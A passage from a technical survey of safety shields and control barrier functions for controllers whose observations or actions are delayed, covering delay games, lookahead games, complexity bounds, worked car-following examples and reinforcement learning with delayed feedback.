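Random delay produces only a quarter more states than a constant delay of three rounds, but the calculation takes 16 times as long for the car and almost three times as long for the gridworld. One likely reason is that each state has more possible successors, since the known state can stay where it is or move forward by up to four rounds, instead of always moving forward by one.

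The largest calculation took 66 minutes and produced a shield of less than 50 MB. The worst-case shield for two cars at a crossing took under three minutes, though it covered about 31 million combinations of states and pending actions. The two programs ran on different machines, but a calculation with probabilities is inherently slower because it has to update the probability of every state repeatedly until no value changes by more than one millionth, while solving a safety game requires marking each lost state only once.

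### Two simulations

In the car-following simulation, the robot car had to stay at least 5 m behind the leader for 100 seconds. Its controller was a neural network that had learned to drive as far as possible with few collisions. The leader could accelerate or brake at up to 0.2 m/s² and the follower at up to 0.5 m/s². Because the follower can brake harder, it can compensate for a delay by keeping a somewhat longer distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same speed when the leader brakes as hard as it can, and the follower does the same three seconds later. The gap shrinks by 0.9 m before the follower brakes and by another 0.6 m before their speeds match again, so the delay shortens the gap by 1.5 m in total.

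In the gridworld, the robot had to cross to the opposite corner within 50 rounds without touching a moving obstacle. An episode was a win if the robot arrived, a loss if it collided and a draw if it did neither. In both simulations, the maximum delay ranged from 0 to 3 rounds. When the delay was random, observations usually had an age of 0, with a low probability of other values.

As the constant delay grew, fewer starting states had a safety probability above 95%. For the same required safety, the car kept a longer distance and the gridworld robot had more draws. Raising the required safety had a similar effect. The robot collided less often but also won less often. The unshielded controllers violated the safety rule.

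Reaching the goal is part of the gridworld's rule, so a robot that never arrives has not fulfilled it, and a stricter requirement should lead to more arrivals. The draws may have occurred because the 50-round limit cut off robots that would have arrived later. Or the shield may let the robot put off its task, because staying away from the obstacle scores as well as making progress. We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right.

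With a maximum delay of three rounds, the shield that used the delay probabilities had more safe starting states than the shield for a constant delay. With it, the gridworld robot also had more wins and fewer draws, and the car followed more closely.

### Two model cars on Wi-Fi

For the hardware test, Narasimhan and colleagues used two F1/10 cars, self-driving model racing cars one tenth of full size. The follower scanned its surroundings with a laser and sent the data over Wi-Fi to a server, which estimated the state and sent back a speed. The follower had to follow the leader as quickly as possible without coming closer than 0.2 m.

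They estimated the delay probabilities from several recordings of the Wi-Fi delay, grouped into three values 100 milliseconds apart. They set ε to 0.95 directly instead of searching for it. They therefore showed how the shield behaves but gave no overall safety probability, since a threshold of 0.95 for each action may allow a much higher total risk.

Without the shield, the follower came closer than the 0.2 m limit. With it, the follower kept to the limit in the recorded runs, whether the shield assumed a constant delay or used the delay probabilities. In one run, the delay stayed below 100 milliseconds for the first ten seconds, and the follower kept an average distance of less than 1.25 m. When the delay rose to about 200 milliseconds, the distance grew to around 1.5 m. The shield mostly intervened when the cars were close together, and the constant-delay version did not intervene beyond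 about 2.25 m.

The follower stayed closer to the leader when the shield used the delay probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they do not report how many separate runs the test covers. Successive distances in one run depend heavily on one another, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence.

The random-delay shield has two advantages over the constant-delay shield, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. It knows the delay probabilities, and it uses fresh observations as soon as they arrive, whereas the constant-delay shield ignores every observation that arrives early. Using fresh observations requires only a timestamp, not the probabilities, and can alone make a large difference, as it did for the rover whose reports sometimes went missing but never came late.

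A fair test would therefore include a shield that uses the current delay but plans for the worst possible future delays. The strategies that Chen and colleagues designed for lost messages already work this way. Any further gain over that shield would come from the delay probabilities, though part of it might come from the skipped violations, which make a random-delay model look safer than it is.

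### When the delay probabilities are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the delay probabilities are right, and designers have to estimate them from recordings. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields built on estimated probabilities in three simulated environments, including two versions of the game Pacman. The environments had no delay, and the unknown probabilities were those of the system's own movements, estimated from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often failed to meet the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate in number, even though its agents earned high rewards.

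Their alternative replaces each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield must then keep the system safe for every combination of probabilities within the intervals. If all the intervals are correct, the guarantee holds for the real system. In the experiments, these shields always met the safety requirement. With few samples they were very cautious, and in one Pacman version they could not be built at all until there were enough. With more samples, the rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments support the proof but could not detect small shortfalls in safety.

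Nobody has yet applied this method to delayed shields, but the delay table would be a convenient place to start. With three possible delays, it contains only eight probabilities, because the delay can grow by at most one at a time. The same eight apply in every state of the system.

Suppose a recording contains 300 rounds with a delay of one, and the delay never rises to two in the next round. The observed frequency of a rise is 0, so a shield built on it would treat a rise as impossible. For all eight intervals to be correct together with 95% confidence, the interval for the probability of a rise must extend up to 1.9%.

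Observing a rare delay many times requires a long recording. If a delay of two occurs in 1% of rounds, observing it 300 times takes 30,000 rounds, or 50 minutes at 100 milliseconds per round.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that samples alone can never prove that an event is impossible, so they assume that every possible event has a known minimum probability. For a network, that assumption would have to cover delays longer than any in the recording, so the designer still has to judge the maximum delay.

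The model also assumes that the next delay depends only on the current one. But a robot may lose its connection when it drives behind a concrete wall, and a busy network may stay busy after one message gets through quickly. Intervals can cover this too, since the imagined opponent may choose different probabilities at each moment based on everything that has happened so far. They must then be wide enough for the worst conditions, whereas an interval calculated from a recording that mixes good and bad conditions describes only the average.

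At the extreme, the designer lets every interval run from 0 to 1. The shield then uses the timestamps and the maximum delay but makes no assumption about how likely any delay is. The comparison on the model cars lacks this shield. It would have as many states as the random-delay model (75,504 for the car-following task) and would need recordings of the delay only to justify the maximum.

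## How much delay a controller can tolerate

The incremental algorithm stops when it finds a delay at which the agent loses. It has no rule for when to stop if the agent keeps winning. In one of Chen and colleagues' small test games, the agent was still winning at a delay of 30 moves when the one-hour limit ran out. A designer would like to know in advance a deciding delay, which is a delay at which winning guarantees that the agent also wins at every longer delay.

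A longer delay never helps the agent, so in each game either there is a longest tolerable delay or the agent can win at every delay. A deciding delay therefore always exists. In 2020, it remained an open question how to calculate one from the game graph without solving the game for each delay in turn.

### A bound from the cycles of the graph

Chen and colleagues conjectured that an agent wins at every delay if it wins at one particular delay, which depends on the game graph. This delay, counted in moves, is the sum of three numbers: the least common multiple of the lengths of all the cycles in the graph, the length of the longest path without repetitions from the start into a cycle, and the length of the longest such path from a cycle to an unsafe state. They must mean cycles that visit no state twice, since otherwise the lengths have no limit.

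The idea comes from how the algorithm forms each new table, which is by intersecting sets of safe actions along the moves of the graph. There are only finitely many sets to combine. A play on a cycle of 4 moves and a play on a cycle of 6 are both back where they started after 12 moves, so Chen and colleagues expected the algorithm to have produced every combination by then. The three-state game has cycles of these two lengths, so the formula gives 12 moves plus a short path.

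Researchers knew of games in which the longest tolerable delay is exponential in the size of the graph. These examples came from work on a different kind of game, and the researchers suspected they were special cases. They wanted a bound that reflects each graph's structure.

### Games with lookahead

In these games, an input player and an output player each write an endless sequence of letters, and a rule determines which pairs of sequences win for the output player. The players normally take turns, but with a lookahead of k, the input player writes k extra letters at the start, so the output player always sees k letters further ahead.

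*Degrees of Lookahead in Regular Infinite Games* (Holtmann, Kaiser and Thomas, 2012) gives a practical reason to study lookahead. An engineer can put a buffer in front of a controller so that it reads the next few inputs before it answers the current one. If no ordinary controller meets a specification, the engineer can use the theory to determine whether a buffer would help and how long it must be. In 1972, Hosch and Landweber had found a method for deciding whether some fixed lookahead is enough. They used a circuit-theory result by Shimon Even and Meyer (1968), who showed how to test whether equations between streams of bits have a solution with a finite delay.

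Holtmann and colleagues proved that, for rules a finite automaton can check, if the output player can win with some lookahead, even one that keeps growing during play, it can win with a fixed lookahead at most doubly exponential in the size of the automaton. Klein and Zimmermann (2014), in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, lowered this bound to a single exponential and proved that some games need exponential lookahead.

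One of the games uses the digits from 1 to n. The output player names a digit on its first move and wins if the input player ever writes that digit twice with no larger digit in between. The input player's first digit is ignored.

With three digits, the input player can open with any digit and then write 1213121. This sequence contains no losing pair, so a lookahead of seven does not help the output player. Once the output player has named a digit, the input player never writes that digit again. But every sequence of eight digits contains a losing pair. To avoid one, the input player can write 3 only once, and the stretches before and after it contain only 1s and 2s. By the same reasoning, each stretch can contain 2 only once and has at most three digits, so the whole sequence has at most seven. With a lookahead of eight, the output player therefore finds a losing pair, names its digit and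 wins. Each additional digit doubles the lookahead the output player needs, so n digits require a lookahead of 2ⁿ.

### The agent as the input player

In *Strategies Resilient to Delay*, Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann (2023) connected the two theories by treating the agent as the input player, since delay harms the agent and lookahead harms the input player. The environment becomes the output player, who benefits from the lookahead and wins if play reaches an unsafe state.

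An agent whose observations are d rounds old has a winning strategy exactly when the input player has one in the delay game where the output player gets a lookahead of d. The agent chooses its first d + 1 actions before it sees any of the environment's moves, and each later action knowing all of those moves except the last d. The input player knows exactly as much about the output player's letters when it writes its own, so the same strategy works in both games.

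The output player has an advantage over the environment because it sees d of the environment's moves in advance. This advantage does not affect whether the agent has a winning strategy, just as the environment's ability to read the pending actions does not affect it in the queue game.

It does affect the result for the environment. If the environment has a winning strategy, the output player can use it too by ignoring what it sees in advance. But the output player may also win with a strategy that uses this lookahead, and the environment cannot copy such a strategy.

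Earlier papers disagreed about whether games with delay and games with lookahead reduce to each other. Holtmann and colleagues remarked in passing that they do, because lookahead and delay are symmetric in the two players. Chen and colleagues rejected this because one player always has a winning strategy in a game with lookahead, but not always in a game with delay. The 2023 result supports Holtmann and colleagues for the agent and Chen and colleagues for the environment. Chen and colleagues' queue game was in effect already a game with lookahead.

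### Surviving every delay means surviving blind

The translation also works in the other direction and enlarges the game only moderately, so Klein and Zimmermann's bounds carry over to delayed games. Fränzle and colleagues prove in the full version of 2025 that if an agent wins a safety game of size s at a delay of 2ˢ rounds, it wins at every delay. The size s counts the game's states, both players' actions and the states of an automaton that checks the rule.

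A direct argument for safety games also follows from how Klein and Zimmermann treat rules about reaching a goal. An agent that wins at every delay does not need observations at all. To win at a delay of d rounds, it must have a sequence of d + 1 blind opening actions that is safe whatever the environment does, so an agent that wins at every delay has safe openings of every length. Because the agent has only finitely many actions, there is then an infinite sequence whose every beginning is a safe opening. This infinite sequence is safe too, because any violation would have to happen after finitely many rounds.

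An agent that wins at a long enough delay wins at every delay. Before its first observation arrives, the agent acts blind, and after each action there is a set of states the game may be in. With n safe agent states, there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 different sets, so if the agent takes more than 2ⁿ − 1 blind actions, one set must occur twice. The agent can then repeat the actions between the two occurrences forever and stay safe without using any observations.

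The three-state game has three agent states and so only seven possible sets. An agent that won there at a delay of six rounds would win at every delay. The general formula puts this threshold much higher, at 2¹⁴ or 16,384 rounds, because the game has a size of 14. For the model of two cars at a crossing, which has over a million states, even the number of sets has more than 300,000 digits, and no designer will run the incremental algorithm to a delay that long.

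A more practical test is whether the agent can stay safe without receiving any observations. It can in the test game that Chen and colleagues ran up to 30 moves, because the environment never has a choice. The car in the pedestrian model can too if it starts far enough away, because it can brake to a standstill and stay there, and a stationary car never breaks that model's rule. A shield for this car therefore exists at every delay, although at long delays it may allow little besides braking. The robot in the escape game can't stay safe by stopping, because the child can walk up to it wherever it stands.

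### Which conjecture is proved

Fränzle and colleagues state that they have proved the conjecture of Chen and colleagues, but they prove only that some deciding delay is at most exponential in the size of the game. The original formula with cycle lengths would imply this bound, because the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n grows exponentially with n. The bound does not imply the formula, and the formula is false. The game with digits is a counterexample, though Fränzle and colleagues do not discuss the formula's failure.

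In the delayed version, the agent writes the digits and the environment names one of them in the first round. After that, each state only has to record the named digit, its status (whether the agent has written it since the last larger digit), and whose turn it is. That takes four states per digit, plus two at the start and two for a game already lost, so three digits need 16 states. Play returns to the same state after 2 moves if the status stays the same, and after 4 if it changes and changes back. The graph has no other cycles, so the least common multiple of the cycle lengths is 4. A generous count of the connecting paths adds 6, so under the conjecture the deciding delay is at most 10 moves, or five rounds.

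At a delay of five rounds, the agent wins by writing 1213121 from the second round onwards, because it learns the named digit before the sequence runs out. This also works at a delay of seven rounds. At eight rounds, the agent has to write eight digits that count before it knows which one the environment has named, so it may lose. With ten digits, the graph has 44 states and the agent tolerates a delay of 1,023 rounds, but the cycles are no longer than before and the conjecture still gives five rounds.

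The same game shows that the exponential bound is tight, because the longest tolerable delay doubles with each additional digit while the graph grows by only four states. (Fränzle and colleagues' theorem puts the limit at about 2ⁿ moves, but their proof gives 2ⁿ rounds, which is twice as long.)

### How hard the question is

The method also works for other rules. The table lists Fränzle and colleagues' results on the question of whether the agent wins at every delay, and the size of the delay that decides it.

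| The agent's rule | Difficulty of the question | Deciding delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never reach an unsafe state | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| Reachability: reach a goal at some point | EXPTIME-complete | exponential |
| Parity: any rule that a finite automaton can check on endless plays | EXPTIME-complete | exponential |
| LTL: a formula of linear temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" | 3EXPTIME-complete | triply exponential |

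A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME refers to exponential running time, and 3EXPTIME to running time that grows as a tower of three exponentials. The deciding delays are tight in every row, so some games need delays of that order.

Safety is the easiest case in the table, as the example of a blind agent illustrates. To test a sequence of actions for this agent, a program only has to store the current set of possible states and count the rounds. This takes little memory, although searching through the sequences may take very long.

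Reachability is harder because an agent can win at every delay and still need its observations to do so. In an example from Klein and Zimmermann, the input player writes a, b or c at each turn. The output player chooses b or c as its first letter, and the input player must write the other of those two before it writes the chosen one. An agent in the input player's position can write a until it learns the environment's choice, however late, and then write the correct letter. If it never learned the choice, no sequence would be certain to succeed.

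The exact complexity of deciding whether the agent wins a safety game at a given delay is still unknown. Fränzle and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the delay is written in binary. The best known general method builds the queue into the graph and takes doubly exponential time, because a delay of a million rounds takes only 20 binary digits to write but requires a queue with a million places. This complexity hardly matters for the shielding experiments, which use delays of one to three rounds.

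Finding the longest tolerable delay corresponds, in games with lookahead, to finding the shortest lookahead with which the output player wins. Zimmermann (2020), in *Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games*, notes that exhaustive search finds the exact minimum in doubly exponential time, and gives an algorithm that approximates it in exponential time. For games in real time, *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* proves that deciding whether a delayed agent can reach a goal is EXPTIME-hard.

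### Games that neither side is sure to win

Fränzle and colleagues describe a guessing game that ends after one guess. The environment uses its first move to predict whether the agent's second action will be heads or tails. The agent loses if the prediction is right.

Without delay, the agent sees the prediction and does the opposite. With a delay of one round or more, neither side has a winning strategy, as in the matching game, because each has to guess the other's choice. In the corresponding game with lookahead, the output player sees the second action and names it, so it always wins.

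With delay, it is common for neither side to have a winning strategy. Delay does not change what the environment can see or do, so an environment that has no winning strategy without delay has none with delay either. If the agent has a winning strategy without delay but loses it when the delay grows, then neither side has one at that delay or any longer one. This happens in all of Chen and colleagues' escape games at a delay of 3 moves, where the robot can no longer guarantee that it will avoid the child, but the child cannot guarantee catching it.

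### What random choices add

In the guessing game, an agent that tosses a coin for its second action is safe with probability ½, whatever the environment predicts. The environment can limit any agent to ½ by tossing a coin as well.

For some rules, chance can help the agent even more. In another game by Fränzle and colleagues, the players take turns showing heads or tails, and the agent wins as soon as it shows the opposite of the environment's last choice. A delayed agent that keeps tossing a coin wins with probability 1, because the environment cannot keep matching it forever. Yet no strategy makes the agent certain to win, since every toss might match. In the version with lookahead, the output player sees each toss in advance and can always copy it, so the input player never wins. The equivalence between the agent and the input player therefore holds for certain wins but not for wins with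 probability 1.

This can happen only because the agent's task is to reach something. In a safety game, an agent that can win with probability 1 can also win with certainty. Suppose a randomised strategy that wins with probability 1 could lead to an unsafe state in some play. That state comes after finitely many rounds, and the strategy chooses each action on the way with positive probability. If the environment makes the moves of that play, the agent therefore reaches the unsafe state with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption. So every action the strategy might choose is safe, and the agent can pick any of them each time without randomising.

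When observations are delayed, the highest probability of safety an agent can guarantee may be any rational number n/m between 0 and 1. Suppose the environment picks an integer b from 0 to m − 1, and then the agent picks an integer a from the same range. The agent stays safe if the remainder of a + b on division by m is less than n. Without delay, the agent sees b and can always choose a safe a. If delay hides b, its best strategy is to choose each integer with equal probability. All remainders are then equally likely whatever b is, so the agent is safe with probability exactly n/m. It cannot do better if the environment also chooses each b with equal probability.

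In Fränzle and colleagues' own version, the agent picks first, and the delay must keep the environment from seeing that pick. This conflicts with their definition of the game, in which the environment sees all past moves. Letting the environment pick first avoids the conflict and gives the same probabilities.

With m = 1,000 and n = 999, a delayed agent can be safe with probability 99.9%, but the incremental algorithm still outputs that the agent loses, the same result it gives when a violation is unavoidable. No shield can guarantee safety in this game, even if it chooses its corrective actions at random.

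A shield that only has to keep the risk below a limit could benefit from random choices. If it always picked the same number, an environment with access to its program could make it fail every time, whereas picking at random would let it succeed 99.9% of the time. Random choices would not help the random-delay shields of Narasimhan and colleagues, because they assume an environment that moves with fixed probabilities and so cannot exploit a predictable choice.

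## Delay in continuous time and space

A real car's position and speed change continuously. To compute a shield on a finite graph, the designer divides distance and speed into cells and time into steps. The guarantee holds for the real car only if the model allows for every position within a cell.

### What the grid costs

Suppose a car drives at exactly 5 m/s, the cells are 2 m long and a step lasts half a second. The model records only the cell, so at the start the car may be anywhere between 0 and 2 m. After one step it is between 2.5 and 4.5 m, so the model has to include two cells. The next step leads from these two cells to three, so after one second the model allows any position from 4 to 10 m, although the car must be between 5 and 7 m.

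Shorter steps widen the range of predicted positions if the cells stay the same size. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car covers only 0.5 m per step, but each step still adds a cell to the range. After one second, the range runs from 0 to 22 m, which includes the car standing still. The designer therefore has to shrink the cells along with the steps. Cells of 0.2 m reduce the width of the range to 2.2 m, but one car then has ten times as many possible positions, and two cars have a hundred times as many combinations. Rounding positions to cells adds error throughout the delay, which widens the predicted state set. Shorter steps also lengthen the queue of pending actions.

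Cano and colleagues tested how computation time grows with the size of such models, without delay. Their car moves on a flat grid, and the shield limits its speed, acceleration, jerk and the rate at which jerk changes. On a grid of 471 by 121 positions, computing the shield directly took 48 seconds and 2.5 GB of memory. With 541 positions along the longer side, it exceeded the 60-second time limit. Solving for the motion limits one after another took 24 seconds on this larger grid, but also ran out of time when they raised the top speed from 12 to 16 cells per step and loosened most of the limits. Smaller cells increase both the number of positions and the speed in cells per step. For a limit on jerk, halving the width and height of the cells increases their bound on the running time about 1,000-fold.

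### Barriers instead of cells

Engineers can avoid the grid and describe safety without listing states by using a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If h starts out positive and the system's equations never let it fall below zero, the system stays safe. A function that proves this for a given system is called a barrier certificate.

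*Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2005) extended barrier certificates to systems with delay. When a system's motion depends on its past, its current state alone does not determine what happens next, so the barrier may have to take the recent history as input. *Control Barrier Functionals* (2022) uses barriers of this kind to choose control commands for systems with delay.

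Bai and others (2021) introduced delay hybrid automata to model hybrid systems with delays. A hybrid system changes continuously within a mode and sometimes jumps to another mode. A heating system is an example. Suppose the radiators warm a room by 0.1 °C per minute and continue to do so for ten minutes after the boiler stops. To keep the room at or below 22 °C, the controller has to stop the boiler at 21 °C. Cano Córdoba and colleagues object that a computer observes the system only at separate moments, so a shield based on this continuous model would also have to account for what happens between observations.

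### The barrier condition

A certificate checks a controller that already exists. A control barrier function also tells the controller which commands it may give. The condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses a simpler version for a controller that acts at fixed moments. Each new value of h must be at least a fixed fraction of the previous one. If the fraction is 0.9 and h starts at 10, then after n steps h is at least 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is always positive.

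A safety filter applies this condition as a post-shield would. It takes the command the ordinary controller proposes and finds the closest command that meets the condition. It solves this problem as each situation arises, so it needs no precomputed table.

### Predicting the present state

With delay, the filter has to apply the condition to the state the system will be in when the command takes effect. Jankovic did this for linear systems in 2018. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), by Singletary and others, treated systems whose controller updates its command at fixed moments. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021), by Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, extended the method to continuous-time nonlinear systems that share their surroundings with other moving agents.

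The filter starts from the last observed state and uses the stored commands to calculate the motion during the delay. Suppose a car was observed one second ago at a speed of 20 m/s and has braked at 1 m/s² since then. Its speed is now 19 m/s, and it has covered 19.5 m.

Molnar and colleagues prove that this guarantees safety if the prediction is exact. The predicted state then follows the same equations as a system without delay, so the ordinary safety theorem applies. The proof assumes that the system stays safe during the first delay period, before the filter's commands take effect. An agent in a delayed game needs safe opening actions for the same reason.

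The stored commands correspond to the queue of pending actions. The filter only has to process the commands the controller actually gave, not every possible queue, so doubling the delay doubles the motion it has to calculate.

### A worked example

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s behind another car that drives at a constant 15 m/s. The rule is that the gap in metres must be at least as large as the follower's speed in metres per second, which keeps the cars one second apart. Let g be the gap, v the follower's speed, w the leader's speed and u the follower's acceleration. The barrier is h = g − v, and it changes at a rate of w − v − u. With γ = 1, the condition becomes

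u ≤ (w − v) + (g − v).

The follower's own controller always commands zero acceleration, so the filter intervenes only when the right-hand side is negative. Observations arrive one second late. While neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 5 m in that second.

The table shows the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each of three filters allows if the follower has coasted for the last second. The third filter also accounts for possible braking by the leader, as explained below.

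| Observed gap | Filter that ignores the delay | Filter that predicts the present | Prediction with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 10 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 30 m | 5 | 0 | −3.75 |
| 25 m | 0 | −5 | −8.75 |

The filter with the prediction starts to brake when the observed gap is 30 m and the true gap is 25 m. From then on, h falls from 5 towards 0 without reaching it. The braking never exceeds 1.8 m/s², and the follower settles at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m.

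The filter that ignores the delay starts to brake when the observed gap is 25 m. The true gap is then 20 m, so h is already 0, and the follower is still closing at 5 m/s. Because of the delay, the filter brakes too late and too hard, at up to 6.2 m/s², and the follower still ends up about 2 m too close for its speed.

Molnar and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated Segway that had to duck under a moving obstacle. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a filter designed for no delay produced much larger motor commands than it did without the delay, and the Segway still hit the obstacle.

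### A margin for what the other driver may do

The calculation assumed that the leader keeps its speed. If the leader can brake at up to 2.5 m/s², it may have lost 2.5 m/s in the last second and be 1.25 m further back than predicted. The third filter uses these worst-case values in the condition, which lowers the permitted acceleration by 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 m/s². The follower then starts to brake at an observed gap of 33.75 m instead of 30 m. If the leader never brakes, the follower settles at a gap of 18.75 m, which is 3.75 m more than the rule requires.

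A two-second delay would double the possible error in the leader's speed and quadruple the possible error in its position, so the permitted acceleration would fall by 5 + 5 = 10 m/s².

Molnar and colleagues simulated a similar case with a delay of one second and a leader that cruised, braked at 2 m/s² and cruised again. The filter without a prediction broke the rule even while the leader was cruising. The filter that assumed a constant speed kept the rule until the leader braked. With a margin for braking at 2.5 m/s², the follower kept the rule throughout. In the Segway simulation, the filter underestimated the obstacle's speed by 0.05 m/s, which was within the 0.055 m/s error that its margin allowed for. The Segway backed away to gain time and then leaned forward under the obstacle.

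### When the brakes are not strong enough

The worked example puts no limit on the braking the filter can order. Suppose the follower is driving at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a stationary car. Under the one-second rule, h is 10, so the state counts as safe, and the filter orders braking at 10 m/s². If the brakes manage only 1.96 m/s², the follower needs 102 m to stop, and a collision is certain. The backward computation for a safety game would mark this state as lost. With a barrier function, the designer has to choose an h that accounts for the limits of the brakes, and Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that checking this is difficult.

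Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, add the distance a car needs to slow to the leader's speed at full braking. With their numbers, a car at 20 m/s behind a stationary car needs a gap of 141 m: 36 m for a time gap of 1.8 seconds, 102 m for braking and 3 m to spare.

Their filter controls how quickly the command changes, so the current command becomes part of the state and its limit becomes a second barrier. The two barriers can conflict, because the distance rule may require the car to increase its braking faster than the brake limit allows. Kiss and colleagues derive an exact condition for when some command satisfies both, which the designer has to check for the states the car may reach. Adding a margin for prediction errors tightens both requirements, so barriers that were compatible may then conflict.

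In their simulation, the leader drove at a constant 14 m/s and the follower's brakes responded 1.2 seconds late. Without a prediction, the follower broke both the distance rule and the acceleration limit. With an exact prediction, it kept to both, and its speed over time matched that of a car without delay.

Kiss and colleagues then made the filter assume a delay of 0.6 seconds, half the true value. The prediction left out 0.6 seconds of motion, so it overestimates the gap by 3.6 m when the cars are closing at 6 m/s. The follower broke the distance rule when the filter had no margin, but stayed within both limits when it had one. Their theorem guarantees that the limits hold only if the error's effect on the command stays below a bound set by the margin. They don't report how large the effect was in this run, so it isn't clear whether the theorem covered it. The leader never changed its speed,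 so the run didn't test the filter with an unpredictable driver.

A larger margin protects against larger errors but keeps the car further back. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) instead estimates the delay during operation, so the filter can be less conservative. As a next step, Kiss and colleagues propose a test on real hardware that uses such an estimate.

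### One predicted state or a set of them

A filter that predicts a single state relies on an assumption about what the other driver will do during the delay, and its guarantee no longer holds if the driver does something else. A margin requires only a limit on how hard the other driver can brake or accelerate, and its guarantee covers everything the driver can do within that limit. A safety game gives the same kind of guarantee, since the shield checks every state in the predicted set.

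When one car follows another, a margin works as well as the full set of possible states. If the leader has braked as hard as possible for the whole delay, its speed is the lowest possible and its position is the furthest back possible. The filter only needs to check this state, because it is the worst in every respect.

At a crossing, the worst possible state depends on which car goes first. If the shielded car goes first, the danger is that the other car arrives early, and if it goes second, the danger is that the other car is late and still in the way. A margin around one predicted position guards against both errors, so it may stop the shielded car when it could safely have gone first. A game solver checks each possible state and computes what the next observations will reveal. Deciding whether the boat outside the harbour could enter required this information.

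If the incremental algorithm finds no strategy, none exists in the model. But if a barrier filter finds no permitted command, the designer learns only that this barrier doesn't work with these margins, and another barrier might.

The continuous-time theorems also assume that the filter updates its command continuously. If it updates every 0.1 seconds in the worked example, the gap can shrink by half a metre between updates. Singletary and others avoid this assumption by modelling a controller that acts at fixed moments, and say they could extend their method to delay only because of this. When the command stays constant between updates, the commands given during the delay form a finite list.

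### Games with clocks

In a timed game, time is continuous and everything else is finite. A state consists of one of finitely many locations and the values of the game's clocks, which all run at the same speed. The rules can refer to these values. In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, Larsen and Zimmermann let the agent schedule each action some time before it takes effect.

In one example, a box on a conveyor belt passes a drill, a painting station and a piston, and spends between 8 and 10 seconds at each. The piston must kick the box off the belt while the box is in front of it. The controller can order a kick 13 or 22 seconds ahead.

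A box reaches the piston at most 20 seconds after it arrives at the drill, and leaves the piston at least 24 seconds after that arrival. A kick ordered when the box arrives at the drill, with a delay of 22 seconds, is therefore certain to hit it. If the box may spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, a fast box may leave the piston after 18 seconds, while a slow one may not reach it until 20. No single kick time works for both, and Larsen and Zimmermann state that no strategy succeeds in this version, even with the shorter delay.

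No algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can win if any number of actions may be pending. This holds even when the game has no opponent, only one clock and only one possible delay. The proof uses the list of pending actions as the memory of a computer. Whenever an action comes due, the agent schedules it again, so the list can store numbers of any size. An algorithm for these games could therefore decide whether any given computer program ever stops, which is impossible.

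Limiting the number of pending actions removes this obstacle. The game then reduces to an ordinary timed game, which existing software such as UPPAAL can solve. The reduction adds one clock for each action that may be pending, and copies every location for each possible list of actions, delays and clocks. On the conveyor belt, the limit is four pending kicks. The general bound is 810,000 copies of each location, but counting only compatible combinations gives 633. The whole method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Larsen and Zimmermann prove that the problem needs at least exponential time, and the gap between these bounds remains open.

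The limit on pending actions is easy to justify for a shield. A controller that sends one command every 0.1 seconds to brakes that respond after one second never has more than about ten commands waiting. But ten pending commands require ten extra clocks and a very large number of copies, and Larsen and Zimmermann report no experiments testing whether the software can handle this.

A usable shield also needs all the safe actions in each situation, not just confirmation that a winning strategy exists, and it must look them up or compute them in time. In these games, actions take effect after an exactly known delay, but real delays vary. Clocks can measure only time, so a model of a car would still have to divide distance and speed into cells.

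## Learning with delayed observations under a shield

A reinforcement learning agent learns by taking an action, receiving a reward and a new observation, and adjusting its estimate of how much reward that action brings in that situation. This works if the same action in the same observed situation always has the same outcome probabilities, a condition called the Markov property.

Delay breaks this property. Suppose the rover's observations are one round old, the newest shows it 3 m from the edge, and it decides to stay. If its pending action is to back up, it ends the next round no closer than 2 m. If the pending action is to advance, it may go over the edge even though it chose to stay. A learner that sees only "3 m" combines both cases into one estimate that is wrong for each. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) explains that the last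 action sent becomes an unobserved part of the current state. In the paper's experiments, a standard learning algorithm given only the old observations performed almost as badly as random behaviour.

### The enlarged state and its cost

The remedy is the one that works for games, which is to add the pending actions to the observation. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, write this enlarged state at time t as

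(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1}).

The enlarged state has the Markov property, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use it, and the best policy for it is also the best for the delayed problem. The reward must be delayed along with its observation, because an early reward would reveal something about the present state.

As in the queue game, the number of states grows to |S| · |A|^d. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) cites Walsh and colleagues (2009) for this growth. A game solver then needs more computing time, while a learner needs more experience because it learns by trying actions. In the grid where the robot collects treasure, the robot and the kid can each be on 64 squares, and with three pending actions there are 64 million combinations. The learner also has to know where the treasure is, which brings the total to about 4 billion. It therefore needs a neural network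 that generalises from the combinations it has seen. The network's input grows by only one action per round of delay, but the network still has to learn how all the combinations differ.

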